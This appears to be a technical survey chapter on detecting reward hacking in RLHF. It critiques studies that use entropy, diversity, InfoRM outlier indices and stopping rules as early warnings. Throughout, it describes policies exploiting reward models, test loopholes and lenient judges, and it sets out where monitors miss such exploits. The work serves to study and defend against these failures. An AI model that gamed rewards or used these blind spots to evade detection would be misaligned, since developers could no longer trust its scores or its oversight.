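Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, studied policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The training methods included DPO and PPO with several KL penalties. At successive checkpoints, each policy answered the same 64 prompts from an Anthropic dialogue dataset. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward is the helpfulness rating, from 1 to 10, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every answer. GPT-4o-mini gave a second rating.

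Abahana paired each answer with the answer to the same prompt at the next checkpoint, which gave 1,920 transitions, and labeled them by the direction the two main scores moved.

| Label | Proxy | Claude's rating | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | up | up | 100 |
| Reward hacking | up | down | 127 |
| Optimization collapse | down | down | 99 |
| Proxy under-alignment | down | up | 122 |
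| Conservative stagnation | unchanged | unchanged | 748 |
| Mixed or ambiguous | only one of the two changed | | 724 |

One transition labeled reward hacking came from a question about tax software. The earlier answer mentioned H&R Block and TurboTax, and the later one mentioned "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while Claude's rating fell from 6 to 2 and GPT-4o-mini's from 7 to 4.

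Other cases are less clear. In 15 of the 127, the second judge rated the answer as improved. Scores for a single prompt also fluctuate between checkpoints. Both scores changed in 448 transitions, and about 115 of those would have received the reward hacking label even if the directions of the two changes had been unrelated. The label therefore probably covers much ordinary fluctuation as well as real exploitation, and a model that predicts the label may be predicting either.

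### One exploit in six alarms

Abahana fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the next transition would be reward hacking. It used only measurements taken before the transition, including both judges' ratings, the proxy score, KL divergence, answer length, repetition and diversity. On held-out transitions, its ROC-AUC was 0.821, meaning it had an 82.1% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen reward-hacking transition than to a randomly chosen transition of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

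An alarm built on the model would still be wrong most of the time, because only 6.6% of the test transitions were exploits. The model flagged 78.9% of the exploits (its recall), but only 16.7% of its flags were exploits (its precision). In 1,000 transitions, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| Other transitions | 260 | 674 | 934 |
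| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

A flag raises the probability of an exploit from 6.6% to 16.7%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.0%. A developer who reviewed every flagged case would read 31% of the transitions to find 79% of the exploits. The flags therefore help in deciding which answers to check first, as Abahana proposes, but stopping the run at each flag would be a mistake five times out of six. The test set contained only about 38 exploits, so a few cases could change these rates noticeably.

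### Diversity measures that disagree

If low diversity predicted exploitation, the coefficients for distinct-1 and distinct-2 should be negative and the coefficient for repetition should be positive.

| Measurement before the transition | Coefficient | Change in the odds of an exploit when the measurement is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | +0.447 | +56% |
| Distinct-2 | −0.285 | −25% |
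| Repeated three-word sequences | −0.339 | −29% |

Only distinct-2 has the expected sign. If an answer is one standard deviation lower on both distinct measures and one higher on repetition, with everything else unchanged, the predicted odds of an exploit are 39% lower.

An answer that repeats words usually repeats word pairs too, so these measures overlap, and a regression can give overlapping measures opposite signs that partly cancel. The signs therefore don't show that repetitive answers are safe. Abahana warns against reading them causally and publishes no margins of error for them. Without a version of the regression that omits the diversity measures, we also can't tell whether they add anything to the scores, length and KL divergence. The measures describe one answer at a time, so they detect repetition within an answer but would miss a template shared by all 64.

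The strongest predictor was Claude's previous rating, with a coefficient of +0.959. A low previous proxy score also raised the predicted risk. The reward hacking label requires a falling rating and a rising proxy score, so fluctuation alone would produce this pattern. If ratings were random draws from 1 to 10, an answer rated 9 would have an 80% chance of a lower rating next time, and an answer rated 2 would have a 10% chance. Some of the model's predictive success is therefore probably regression to the mean.

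The test was also easier than a real one would be. Abahana split the transitions at random, so the training and test sets share prompts and runs. The later answer in one transition is the earlier answer in the next, so the same text can appear in both sets. Another 512 transitions came from DPO and supervised settings with no exploits, which a model could learn to recognize as safe. Abahana acknowledges the shared prompts and runs and calls for tests on new ones.

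### Three policies and a proposed cause

Developers often keep a policy close to its reference model to guard against exploitation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping it too close leaves the policy with low entropy, and that a low-entropy policy exploits its reward sooner in later training. If this mechanism is right, low entropy would be an early warning of exploitation.

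They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, setting β to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference model. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning against the average score of three small reward models. The gold reward was accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper's measure of cumulative damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, so the policy held closest to its reference model during DPO did worst.

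In the proposed explanation, a high β lowers entropy, which makes the answers less varied. The reward models then disagree more about those answers, and the policy exploits their errors.

The first step of the argument fails because all three policies began reinforcement learning with nearly the same entropy, about 0.81 to 0.82. By comparison, the entropies of the science runs with and without rubric dropout differed by about 0.05. During reinforcement learning, entropy fell by about 0.004 in the least damaged policy and rose by about 0.0025 in the most damaged one. The printed formula also averages over the tokens of the test questions instead of the policy's answers, so it may not measure how varied the answers were.

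The evidence for the later links is mixed. Disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. But most of that rise came between the first two policies, while most of the rise in damage came between the last two. The high-β policy's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, where a reward model should be more reliable. The paper nevertheless concludes that compressed entropy pushed answers away from that data.

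Three policies are too few to establish a trend. The paper emphasizes a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, but three unrelated numbers are in increasing order one time in six by chance. A higher β also meant a stronger penalty during reinforcement learning, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

### A proof of the reverse

Sahoo and colleagues also state a proposition that entropy never increases as β rises. Their proof starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each output's probability is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If the reference model π₀ gives every output the same probability, the entropy H of this policy changes with β as follows:

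dH/dβ = Var(r) / β³

The appendix has β² in the denominator, which doesn't affect the sign. A variance can't be negative, so entropy never decreases as β rises, which is the reverse of the proposition. The appendix describes entropy as "non-decreasing" but then says that this confirms the proposition.

The earlier example with three answers shows the same pattern. Entropy was higher at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.02 because a stronger penalty preserves more of the reference model's variety.

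Neither direction holds for every reference model, because the derivation leaves out the term for the reference model's own probabilities. In the example with an overrated rare answer, training raised entropy above the reference model's, so a stronger penalty would have lowered entropy. A high β can therefore occur with low entropy when the reference model is already narrow, but the proof doesn't show that it always does.

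### A damage score that ignores most of the gap

The damage scores have problems of their own. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divide both rewards by the size of their starting values and subtract:

gap = proxy now / |proxy at start| − gold now / |gold at start|

The damage score adds up the gap over training but counts only the moments when it is positive. For most of training the gap was negative. By the formula, this means that gold, relative to its start, was above the proxy, but the paper interprets it as the proxy overestimating true performance. All three damage scores therefore come from the smaller part of training when the gap was positive.

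Dividing a reward model's score by its starting value is also a poor way to measure how much it rose, because adding a constant to all the scores changes this ratio without changing any of the model's preferences. A rise of 1 adds 10 to the gap if the score starts at 0.1, but only 0.2 if it starts at 5.

In the low-β run, the gap reached −3 million, probably because the model got every answer wrong on the first test. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper adds a constant to the starting value. On the usual reading of the paper's notation, this constant would be about 0.00000012, and an accuracy of 36% divided by it is about 3 million. If this is what happened, a single correct answer on any later test was enough to make the gap very negative, and the low-β policy could add to its damage score only on tests where it got everything wrong. Its low damage score would then be an artifact of the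 bad first test.

Low entropy could still speed up exploitation, as it may have in the science policies that learned by imitating a teacher, but Pessimism's Paradox adds little evidence that it does.

### Exploitation while entropy rises

Some policies become less predictable as they exploit their reward. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In place of the KL penalty, they used a bonus for entropy:

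training reward = proxy reward − (β / answer length) × log π(answer)

The bonus grows as the answer becomes less probable under the policy. GPT-4o-mini judged quality by comparing the summaries with reference summaries. For the smallest model, the bonus shrank during training in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized runs, so an alarm for falling entropy would have flagged the stable runs and missed the overoptimized ones.

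The bonus may have caused this, since it rewarded the policy for entropy. A KL penalty pulls a policy back as it drifts, whereas this bonus rewards it more for producing improbable text. Çağatan and Akgün therefore flipped the sign to reward low entropy. The smallest model then stayed stable at a learning rate that had previously led to overoptimization. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve at any setting, and stronger versions of the flipped term led to overoptimization, as rewarding high entropy had. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting once, and they describe the link between entropy and overoptimization as a correlation.

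Entropy can rise without a bonus too, because rewarding a policy's rare answers flattens its distribution, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment with a planted exploit. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts under visible rules, such as using exactly five sentences, and earned a hidden extra reward for including the word "silver". If a share p of the answers contains the word, the variance of the hidden reward is p(1 − p), which peaks when p is one half. In every run where the exploit took off, the variance within groups of answers to the same prompt peaked within two steps of the word reaching half of the answers, then fell toward zero. A diversity measure that registers this word would rise and fall in the same way.

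The rest of the text can also change. When the hidden word was "Tuesday" and the task was a story about an ancient forest, the share of stories mentioning "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model seems to have switched to a different kind of story, in which a weekday fits more easily. The earlier estimates for goblins and stock closings assumed that the surrounding text stayed the same, so they may leave out side effects like this one.

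A surge in entropy doesn't reliably indicate exploitation either. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes repeated surges in models trained to act as agents, but doesn't show that they were exploiting their reward. In the reasoning runs in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), average entropy surged while the reasoning became noticeably less varied, settling into rigid templates built on words such as "so" and "let".

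Part of the problem is that average entropy mixes successful outputs with failed ones and reasoning with formatting, and also reflects length, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out. The paper recommends measuring entropy separately for outputs that earned the reward and those that did not. This works when the reward is reliable, but otherwise exploits and correct answers fall into the same group because both earned the reward.

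Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare two cases with the same automatic checker. In one, every answer it accepts is correct, and in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the complete training record, including the policy's probabilities, has the same distribution. Any alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both cases. This result extends the earlier calculation with answers A, B and C from a finished policy to a whole training run.

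The result doesn't rule out learning from past runs. A developer who has audited many of them may find that exploited runs usually lose diversity faster, and may reasonably worry when a new run loses it quickly too. But the information about correctness comes from the audits. Abahana's model also had such information, because its inputs included two judges' ratings.

### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

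How often a policy already exploits its reward looks like a better predictor than diversity, because it measures the exploit directly. In Prime Intellect's story task, the hidden word "midnight" appeared in 1.6% of answers at first and took 18 steps to reach half of them, while "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. The time also depended on how the visible task was scored, ranging from 38 to 77 steps when the hidden word was "silver". The exploit spread most slowly when the visible task was hard enough to leave room for improvement but still within the model's reach.

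Deng and colleagues found the starting rate even less reliable in coding tasks. They trained Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems whose tests had a loophole, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploited it. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset than one that rarely did. Onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of programs sampled per problem. It could come earlier when more programs were sampled, perhaps because the policy was more likely to find a rare exploit. It also tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct programs are competing with the exploit.

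An exploit also has to get past the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics against language-model judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They define a pattern's exposure before training as

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

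Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the policy produced most often came first in only 2 of these runs, and the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in 6. The patterns were naturally so rare that the researchers had to add them to the starting model's fine-tuning data. The result may therefore not carry over to exploits that a model develops by itself.

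Exposure still isn't enough, because the same exploit gets a larger advantage on hard problems. In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer's advantage is √(7(1 − q) / (8q)). That is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, a typical early value for the hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, a typical early value for the easy ones. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems.

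Deng and colleagues used these dynamics to build a simulator called SimHack. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and anything else, and learns from real runs how training changes them. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight unseen combinations of settings, with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs with the target settings to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. Because onset varies this much between runs of the same setup, a single run in which diversity fell early and exploitation began early is weak evidence that the two are connected.

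SimHack contains no measure of entropy or diversity. Its data come from 325 training runs, and Deng and colleagues plan to release the sampled programs from every step. Anyone could then measure how varied the programs were before each onset and check whether adding that measurement to SimHack reduces its error.

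## InfoRM: looking for outliers inside the reward model

Diversity measures compare a policy's outputs with each other. A monitor can instead compare them with the reference model's outputs and look for outliers. KL divergence does this with probabilities, while *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the intermediate values that a reward model computes when it scores an answer.

### Compressing an answer to what predicts preference

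An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a list of several thousand numbers, its representation, and calculates the score from that list. Many of these numbers have nothing to do with the answer's quality, and a policy can exploit any that raise the score. InfoRM adds an information bottleneck, a much narrower layer that everything affecting the score has to pass through. It performed best when this layer had 128 numbers.

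Training maximizes the difference between two quantities:

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

X is the pair of answers a labeler compared, Y is the labeler's choice and S is the compressed representation. The first term measures how much information S contains about the choice. The second measures how much other information S contains about the answers, and β (unrelated to the KL penalty's β) sets how heavily that other information is penalized.

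Neither term is practical to calculate, so Miao and colleagues optimize a bound. For each answer, the model produces a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 128 numbers, draws the numbers from those normal distributions, and feeds them to a small network that outputs the score. The loss is the usual −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) plus β times the KL divergence of each answer's distribution from a standard normal. A number that doesn't depend on the answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adds nothing to the loss. Suppose another number has a mean of 1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. At β = 0.1, its KL penalty adds 0.16 to the loss. Using this number therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than 0.16, which is almost a quarter of the 0.69 that pure guessing gives.

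The bottleneck doesn't separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones, so it may keep information about length if labelers chose longer answers. Policies trained against InfoRM still produced shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward model, so the bottleneck seems to have removed some length bias. Perhaps length added little information about the labels once the model had encoded how detailed an answer was. A bias should remain if it predicts the labels well and the model encodes nothing else that provides the same information.

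### Where the exploited answers landed

Miao and colleagues trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, against a standard reward model built from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They then passed the answers of the trained policy and the reference model through InfoRM. Some of the policy's answers were far from the reference model's, and most of the answers that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized were among these outliers. They found the same pattern with prompts from 16 datasets.

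GPT-4 checked responses for severe repetition, needless refusals and drifting off the question. A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), gives some examples. When asked what soil suits a cactus, one policy answered sensibly, wished the user good luck with cactus gardening, and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors. An answer about odd Christmas traditions ended with a long series of good wishes.

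These criteria cover only faults that are easy to see. GPT-4 would have had no instruction to flag a fluent answer that contained a factual error, so the experiment doesn't show whether such answers appear as outliers. The evidence in the 2024 paper is also mostly visual, consisting of two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighboring points together but can distort larger distances. Miao and colleagues don't report what share of the outliers GPT-4 had flagged, or what share of the flagged answers were outliers.

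### The Cluster Separation Index

To follow the outliers during training, Miao and colleagues define the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). They group the policy's outputs in the compressed space using DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance. For each cluster Cᵢ, they find the center and measure the ordinary straight-line distance dᵢ from there to the nearest reference output. The index weights each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster:

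CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| × dᵢ

Suppose the space has two coordinates instead of 128, and the reference outputs lie at (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The policy produces 100 outputs.

| Policy's outputs | Calculation | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster centered at (0.1, 0) | 100 × 0.1 | 10 |
| 90 centered at (0.1, 0), 10 centered at (3, 4) | 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 | 59 |
| All 100 centered at (3, 4) | 100 × 5 | 500 |
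| The same output 100 times, at (0, 0) | 100 × 0 | 0 |

The last policy has lost all its diversity and has the lowest possible index. Because the index is a sum, doubling the number of outputs would roughly double it, so readings are comparable only between samples of the same size.

The index may also miss scattered strange outputs. DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of its clusters, and common implementations give them all the same label. The published pseudocode treats every label as a cluster, so with such an implementation it would average the isolated outputs together. If a reference output is at (0, 0), four outputs at (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5) would average to that same point and add nothing to the index.

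### A gold score and an index, but in different runs

Miao and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated gold reward, following the design of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was based on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to 20,000 instructions, and in one version of the data Miao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels.

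With a standard proxy of 1.4 billion parameters, gold reward fell late in training while proxy reward rose, and the reversed labels made this much worse. With InfoRM as the proxy, both rewards kept rising. A KL penalty with a coefficient of up to 0.001 helped the standard proxy, but stronger penalties lowered the final gold reward, and no setting matched InfoRM. So the bottleneck appears to make a reward model harder to exploit, at least at this scale.

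These runs would have been ideal for testing whether CSI rises before the gold score falls, but the published CSI curves all come from the runs on human comparisons, which have no gold score. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the CSI of the policy trained against the standard reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, and the outliers appeared in the maps at the same time. This is good evidence that CSI detects outliers, but we can't tell whether quality had already been falling for 300 steps or was still rising. Miao and colleagues call the detection timely but list some latency among its limitations.

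An appendix describes a stopping rule based on CSI. At each evaluation, the rule divides the latest change in CSI by the average of all earlier changes, ignoring their direction, and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. If the first four changes are 1, 2, 1 and 2, the next has to exceed 15. A gradual rise can fail to trigger the rule. If every change were twice the one before, training would continue until the 11th evaluation, by which time CSI would have risen by about 2,000 times the first change. The appendix gives no results for the rule.

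### Counting outliers one by one

The 2025 follow-up drops the clusters and tests each output separately. Miao and colleagues estimate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reference outputs' representations, then calculate the Mahalanobis distance of each policy output s:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Mahalanobis distance scales distance by how much ordinary outputs vary in each direction. Suppose ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, with no correlation. An output 3 units from the mean along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, and one 3 units away along the second has a distance of 6, although both have a straight-line distance of 3. In a test on one dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the answers GPT-4 had flagged from the rest, while straight-line distances overlapped heavily. This casts some doubt on CSI,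 although CSI measures distance to the nearest reference output and the test measured distance to the reference distribution as a whole.

If the reference outputs follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives every output a p-value. In the two-axis example, p is 0.32 for the first output and about 1 in 66 million for the second. The new index, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), is the share of outputs with a p-value below 0.01. About 1% of ordinary outputs would fall below that threshold by chance, but the real rate is probably somewhat higher, because Miao and colleagues discard extreme reference outputs to make the rest look more normal, and this shrinks the estimated spread.

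Miao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and tested the outlier pattern on 15 datasets. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 judged the same kind of policy less favorably late in training. They plot both curves but don't calculate which turned first, and these runs again have no gold score.

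This time the appendix includes an early-stopping result. GPT-4 rated the policy from a Llama 2 run stopped at MOP's signal much better than the policy trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. The result covers AlpacaFarm and helpfulness prompts, but not the harmlessness prompts, where exploitation was more common. It also has no comparison with stopping at a fixed step, which may have worked as well.

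### The distance as a penalty

Miao and colleagues also use the distance during training, by subtracting γ × D(s) from the reward. They call this penalty IBL. For Llama 3 on harmlessness prompts, the policy with IBL won 44% of its comparisons with the policy trained on InfoRM alone and lost 18%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 26% and lost 21%.

Their justification also helps explain why outliers might be exploits. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the comparisons determine the weights only roughly. Among all plausible weights, the lowest reward for an output is

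estimated reward − constant × D(s)

The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about the score of an output with a large D(s). Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models estimates the same kind of uncertainty.

The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the answers that people compared. In the experiments, the comparisons came from Anthropic's dataset, but the reference models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An answer could therefore be typical of the reference model but unlike the reward model's training data, and D(s) would then underestimate the risk.

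### When diversity and distance disagree

A policy might gradually move from ordinary answers to a single group of strange answers that the reward model overrates. One simple measure of its diversity is the share of output pairs that contain one ordinary and one strange answer.

| Outputs in the strange group | Pairs that differ | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
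| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Diversity rises and then falls back, as in Prime Intellect's runs, while the share of outliers only rises. An alarm for falling diversity would go off in the second half of this process at the earliest.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the InfoRM paper, measured the two effects separately. Internal deviation was the distance of the policy's smaller clusters from its main one, and external deviation was the distance between the policy's main cluster and the reference model's. Its index was the sum of the two, so greater spread among a policy's own outputs counted as a sign of exploitation.

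A policy can also lose diversity without producing outliers. The larger summarizers trained by Kirk and colleagues may have done this when they wrote nearly the same summary of a post each time. An outlier detector probably would not have flagged them, since a good, typical summary should fall among the reference model's. It probably would have flagged Çağatan and Akgün's smallest policy when that policy overoptimized, even though its entropy was rising, because improbable, low-quality text is likely to fall far from normal outputs. Both predictions are untested, because the InfoRM papers don't report policy entropy or any other diversity measure.

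That omission matters for IBL too. An output exactly at the reference mean has a penalty of zero, so a policy could give the most typical answer every time without being penalized. This is possible even if, as Miao and colleagues argue, IBL leaves the policy freer than a KL penalty does to explore diverse answers.

A large distance can also be a false alarm, because real improvement moves a policy's outputs away from the reference outputs too. InfoRM calculates the score from the compressed representation alone, so a policy can't get unusually high scores without unusual representations. If the score is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, an output that scores k standard deviations above the reference average has a Mahalanobis distance of at least k, whether or not the score is accurate.

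With many coordinates, an output can improve modestly without crossing the threshold. In 128 dimensions, an ordinary output already has a distance of about 11, and the 1% threshold is about 13. An output that shifts in a single direction has to move by roughly 6 standard deviations to have an even chance of crossing it. Mild exploits can therefore go undetected too. Miao and colleagues apply a further mapping that makes exploited answers stand out more, so their own tests may detect smaller shifts.

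### What the detector depends on

The detector needs a reward model with a bottleneck. In a standard reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and often were not exploits by GPT-4's criteria. InfoRM can be trained on the usual comparisons alone, and it doesn't seem to be a worse reward model than the standard one. With Llama 2, it picked the preferred answer in 73.7% of helpfulness comparisons, against 73.6% for the standard model. On Reward Bench, an unfamiliar test, the figures were 68.7% and 64.9%. A team could therefore train its policy against any reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor. The team would still have to generate answers to a fixed set of prompts at each evaluation and run them through a second large model.

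Outliers are defined relative to the reference model's outputs, so if that model has already learned an exploit, answers that use it won't be outliers. In the CHERRL experiments with planted biases, the policies were quickest to exploit features that were already common in successful answers. A comparison with the reference model is most likely to miss those exploits.

CSI and MOP also can't detect an exploit that is invisible in the compressed representation. Suppose a medical answer gives the wrong dose, and InfoRM represents it exactly as it does the correct answer. The two answers get the same reward and the same distance, so the policy can come to give the wrong one more often without any change in CSI or MOP.

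Training the policy against InfoRM may make this worse, because the policy can then learn to exploit errors in the same model that is meant to detect exploitation. In the follow-up, which offers some weak evidence of this, Miao and colleagues describe MOP as consistently low for policies trained against InfoRM. But without IBL, GPT-4's verdicts on these policies' responses to harmlessness prompts worsened late in training. On those prompts, one such policy, based on Qwen2.5, won 30% of its comparisons with a policy trained on a standard reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 38%. MOP did rise on the same prompts in Llama 2 runs with a weak IBL penalty, so it can detect the problem in some cases. A monitor trained on separate preference comparisons would be a safer check, though it could still share the labelers' biases.

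Two later papers look outside the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper compares groups of eight overoptimized and eight normal answers and finds that the policy's internal activity differs between them. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) clusters outputs by their gradients, which describe how training on an output would change the model. The clusters are unlabeled, so a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads 16 typical examples from each and decides which cluster contains the exploits.

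## Entropy alarms and stopping rules

An outlier detector like InfoRM needs a specially trained reward model. Developers can far more easily measure a policy's entropy or the similarity of its answers, and some have used these measures to decide whether a run has gone wrong.

### Similarity as a stand-in for reward hacking

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) called mode collapse "one clear symptom" of reward hacking. Their method draws a batch of answers from the policy, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, fine-tunes the policy on it with a KL penalty, and repeats. Some of their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models learned to apologize while refusing to answer, to claim to work on a big technology company's support team, or to end every answer with irrelevant platitudes.

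To track this, they used METEOR, a score designed for comparing a translation with a reference text. METEOR matches the words of two texts. If P and R are the shares of each text's words that find a match, and the m matched words fall into c unbroken runs, the standard score is

METEOR = [10PR / (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5 (c/m)³]

Suppose two 20-word answers share ten words, so P and R are both 0.5. If the ten words form a single stock closing phrase, the score is 0.50. If they are scattered one at a time through both answers, it is 0.25, so the measure gives extra weight to shared phrases. Mukobi and colleagues averaged it over 16 or 32 pairs of answers from each test dataset. They didn't require both answers in a pair to have the same prompt, so the measure can detect a template that spreads across prompts.

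Two runs differed only in the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0, the policy reached the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar. With a coefficient of 0.35, reward leveled off slightly lower and similarity stayed close to that of the original LLaMA model. Further runs varied the coefficient from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds. When training started from an instruction-tuned model instead of the original one, a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and low similarity.

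This shows a trade-off between proxy reward and diversity, but not that the similar answers were worse. The reported reward came from a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, and Mukobi and colleagues found that it scored answers much as the first one did. They also describe a model finding one good reply and repeating it as an example of reward hacking. Under that definition, similarity can't be independent evidence of exploitation, a problem the wedding policy example also had.

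GPT-4's judgments are a more independent check. In a comparison of eight models, the one trained with this method from the original LLaMA declined, as did both models trained with ordinary RLHF. The one that started from the instruction-tuned model ranked first. The researchers suspect that the models that declined had overoptimized their reward. But the comparison covered only finished models, not the runs with different penalties, so it can't show whether quality fell as similarity rose.

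### An entropy floor of 0.10

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls entropy "the single most predictive panel" on a training dashboard. The book describes runs on one or a few GPUs, with rewards computed by a program. Verma treats a steady fall in entropy from about 0.4 nats per token toward less than 0.05 as a sign of impending mode collapse, and advises intervening when entropy has been below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps. The dashboard also includes the average reward and its spread, KL divergence (with a limit of about 0.5), the size of the gradient, and the share of outputs that a program can't parse.

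According to Verma, most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the training reward visibly breaks. In an exploited run, however, the training reward keeps rising, so there may be no break to count back from. Nor can this lead be used to infer how long before a fall in gold reward the warning would come. The chapter also doesn't report how many healthy runs crossed the same thresholds.

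Verma presents the thresholds as starting points. They need adjusting because initial entropy differed between the book's runs. One version of a search agent started at 0.188 nats and would have to lose 47% of its entropy to reach the floor, while a coding agent started at 0.42 nats and would have to lose 76%.

### Four tokens and almost no reward

The book's most dramatic collapse occurred when Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter coding agent with GRPO to fix real bugs from about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The reward was 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to about four tokens.

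The recommended alarm, which requires ten consecutive entropy readings below 0.10, would have gone off very late. If entropy fell in a straight line, it dropped below 0.10 at step 25, and the alarm would have gone off at step 34, after entropy had stopped falling. If entropy fell by a constant percentage per step, the alarm would have gone off at step 26. According to a caption in the book, a different measure, of the agent's strategy, gave a warning about 15 steps before the collapse.

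Low entropy accompanied a real failure here, but the failure was probably not exploitation. The model rarely fixed a bug, so in most groups every attempt scored 0, which left GRPO nothing to reinforce. A four-token output could hardly contain a fix, so the collapsed policy was not getting reward through an exploit.

Verma suggests that the policy settled on a short, safe output. The reward alone can't explain that, because a short failure scores the same 0 as a long one. Verma also blames update clipping, which is more plausible because clipping lowered entropy even when Park and colleagues assigned rewards by coin flip. Adding a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens driving entropy down, kept the next version from collapsing, but it's unclear which one helped because both were added at once. The sixth version stayed stable for 146 steps but still did not learn to fix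 meaningfully more bugs, so healthy entropy did not indicate progress either.

An entropy alarm can't distinguish this collapse from exploitation, because entropy falls in both. The reward curve helps, because exploitation raises reward and reward did not rise here. But reward also rises when a policy is really improving, and in another of Verma's runs the alarm went off during such an improvement.

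That run trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics. Verma stopped it near step 50 under an entropy-based rule, then resumed it. Its score on held-out problems rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.645 at step 60 and 0.653 at step 70, so the alarm was false. Verma now advises switching to a rule based on held-out scores once a run's stabilizing method has proved effective, and interprets low entropy with rising scores as sharpening rather than collapse.

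### The exploit that held-out accuracy revealed

The book's clearest case of exploitation involved a search agent with 4 billion parameters. Its reward was the sum of five terms: agreement with the correct answer, use of retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. The agent could score well on the other four terms without answering correctly.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact matches |
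|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9% |
| 1,302 | collapse | bad |

The text says reward and accuracy diverged at about step 1,302, but these figures show that accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000. The timeline includes no entropy readings, so we can't tell whether entropy gave any warning. Verma says held-out accuracy revealed the problem. The remedy was to multiply the behavioral terms by F·σ(F), where F is the answer's score for correctness. This factor is 0 for an entirely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one.

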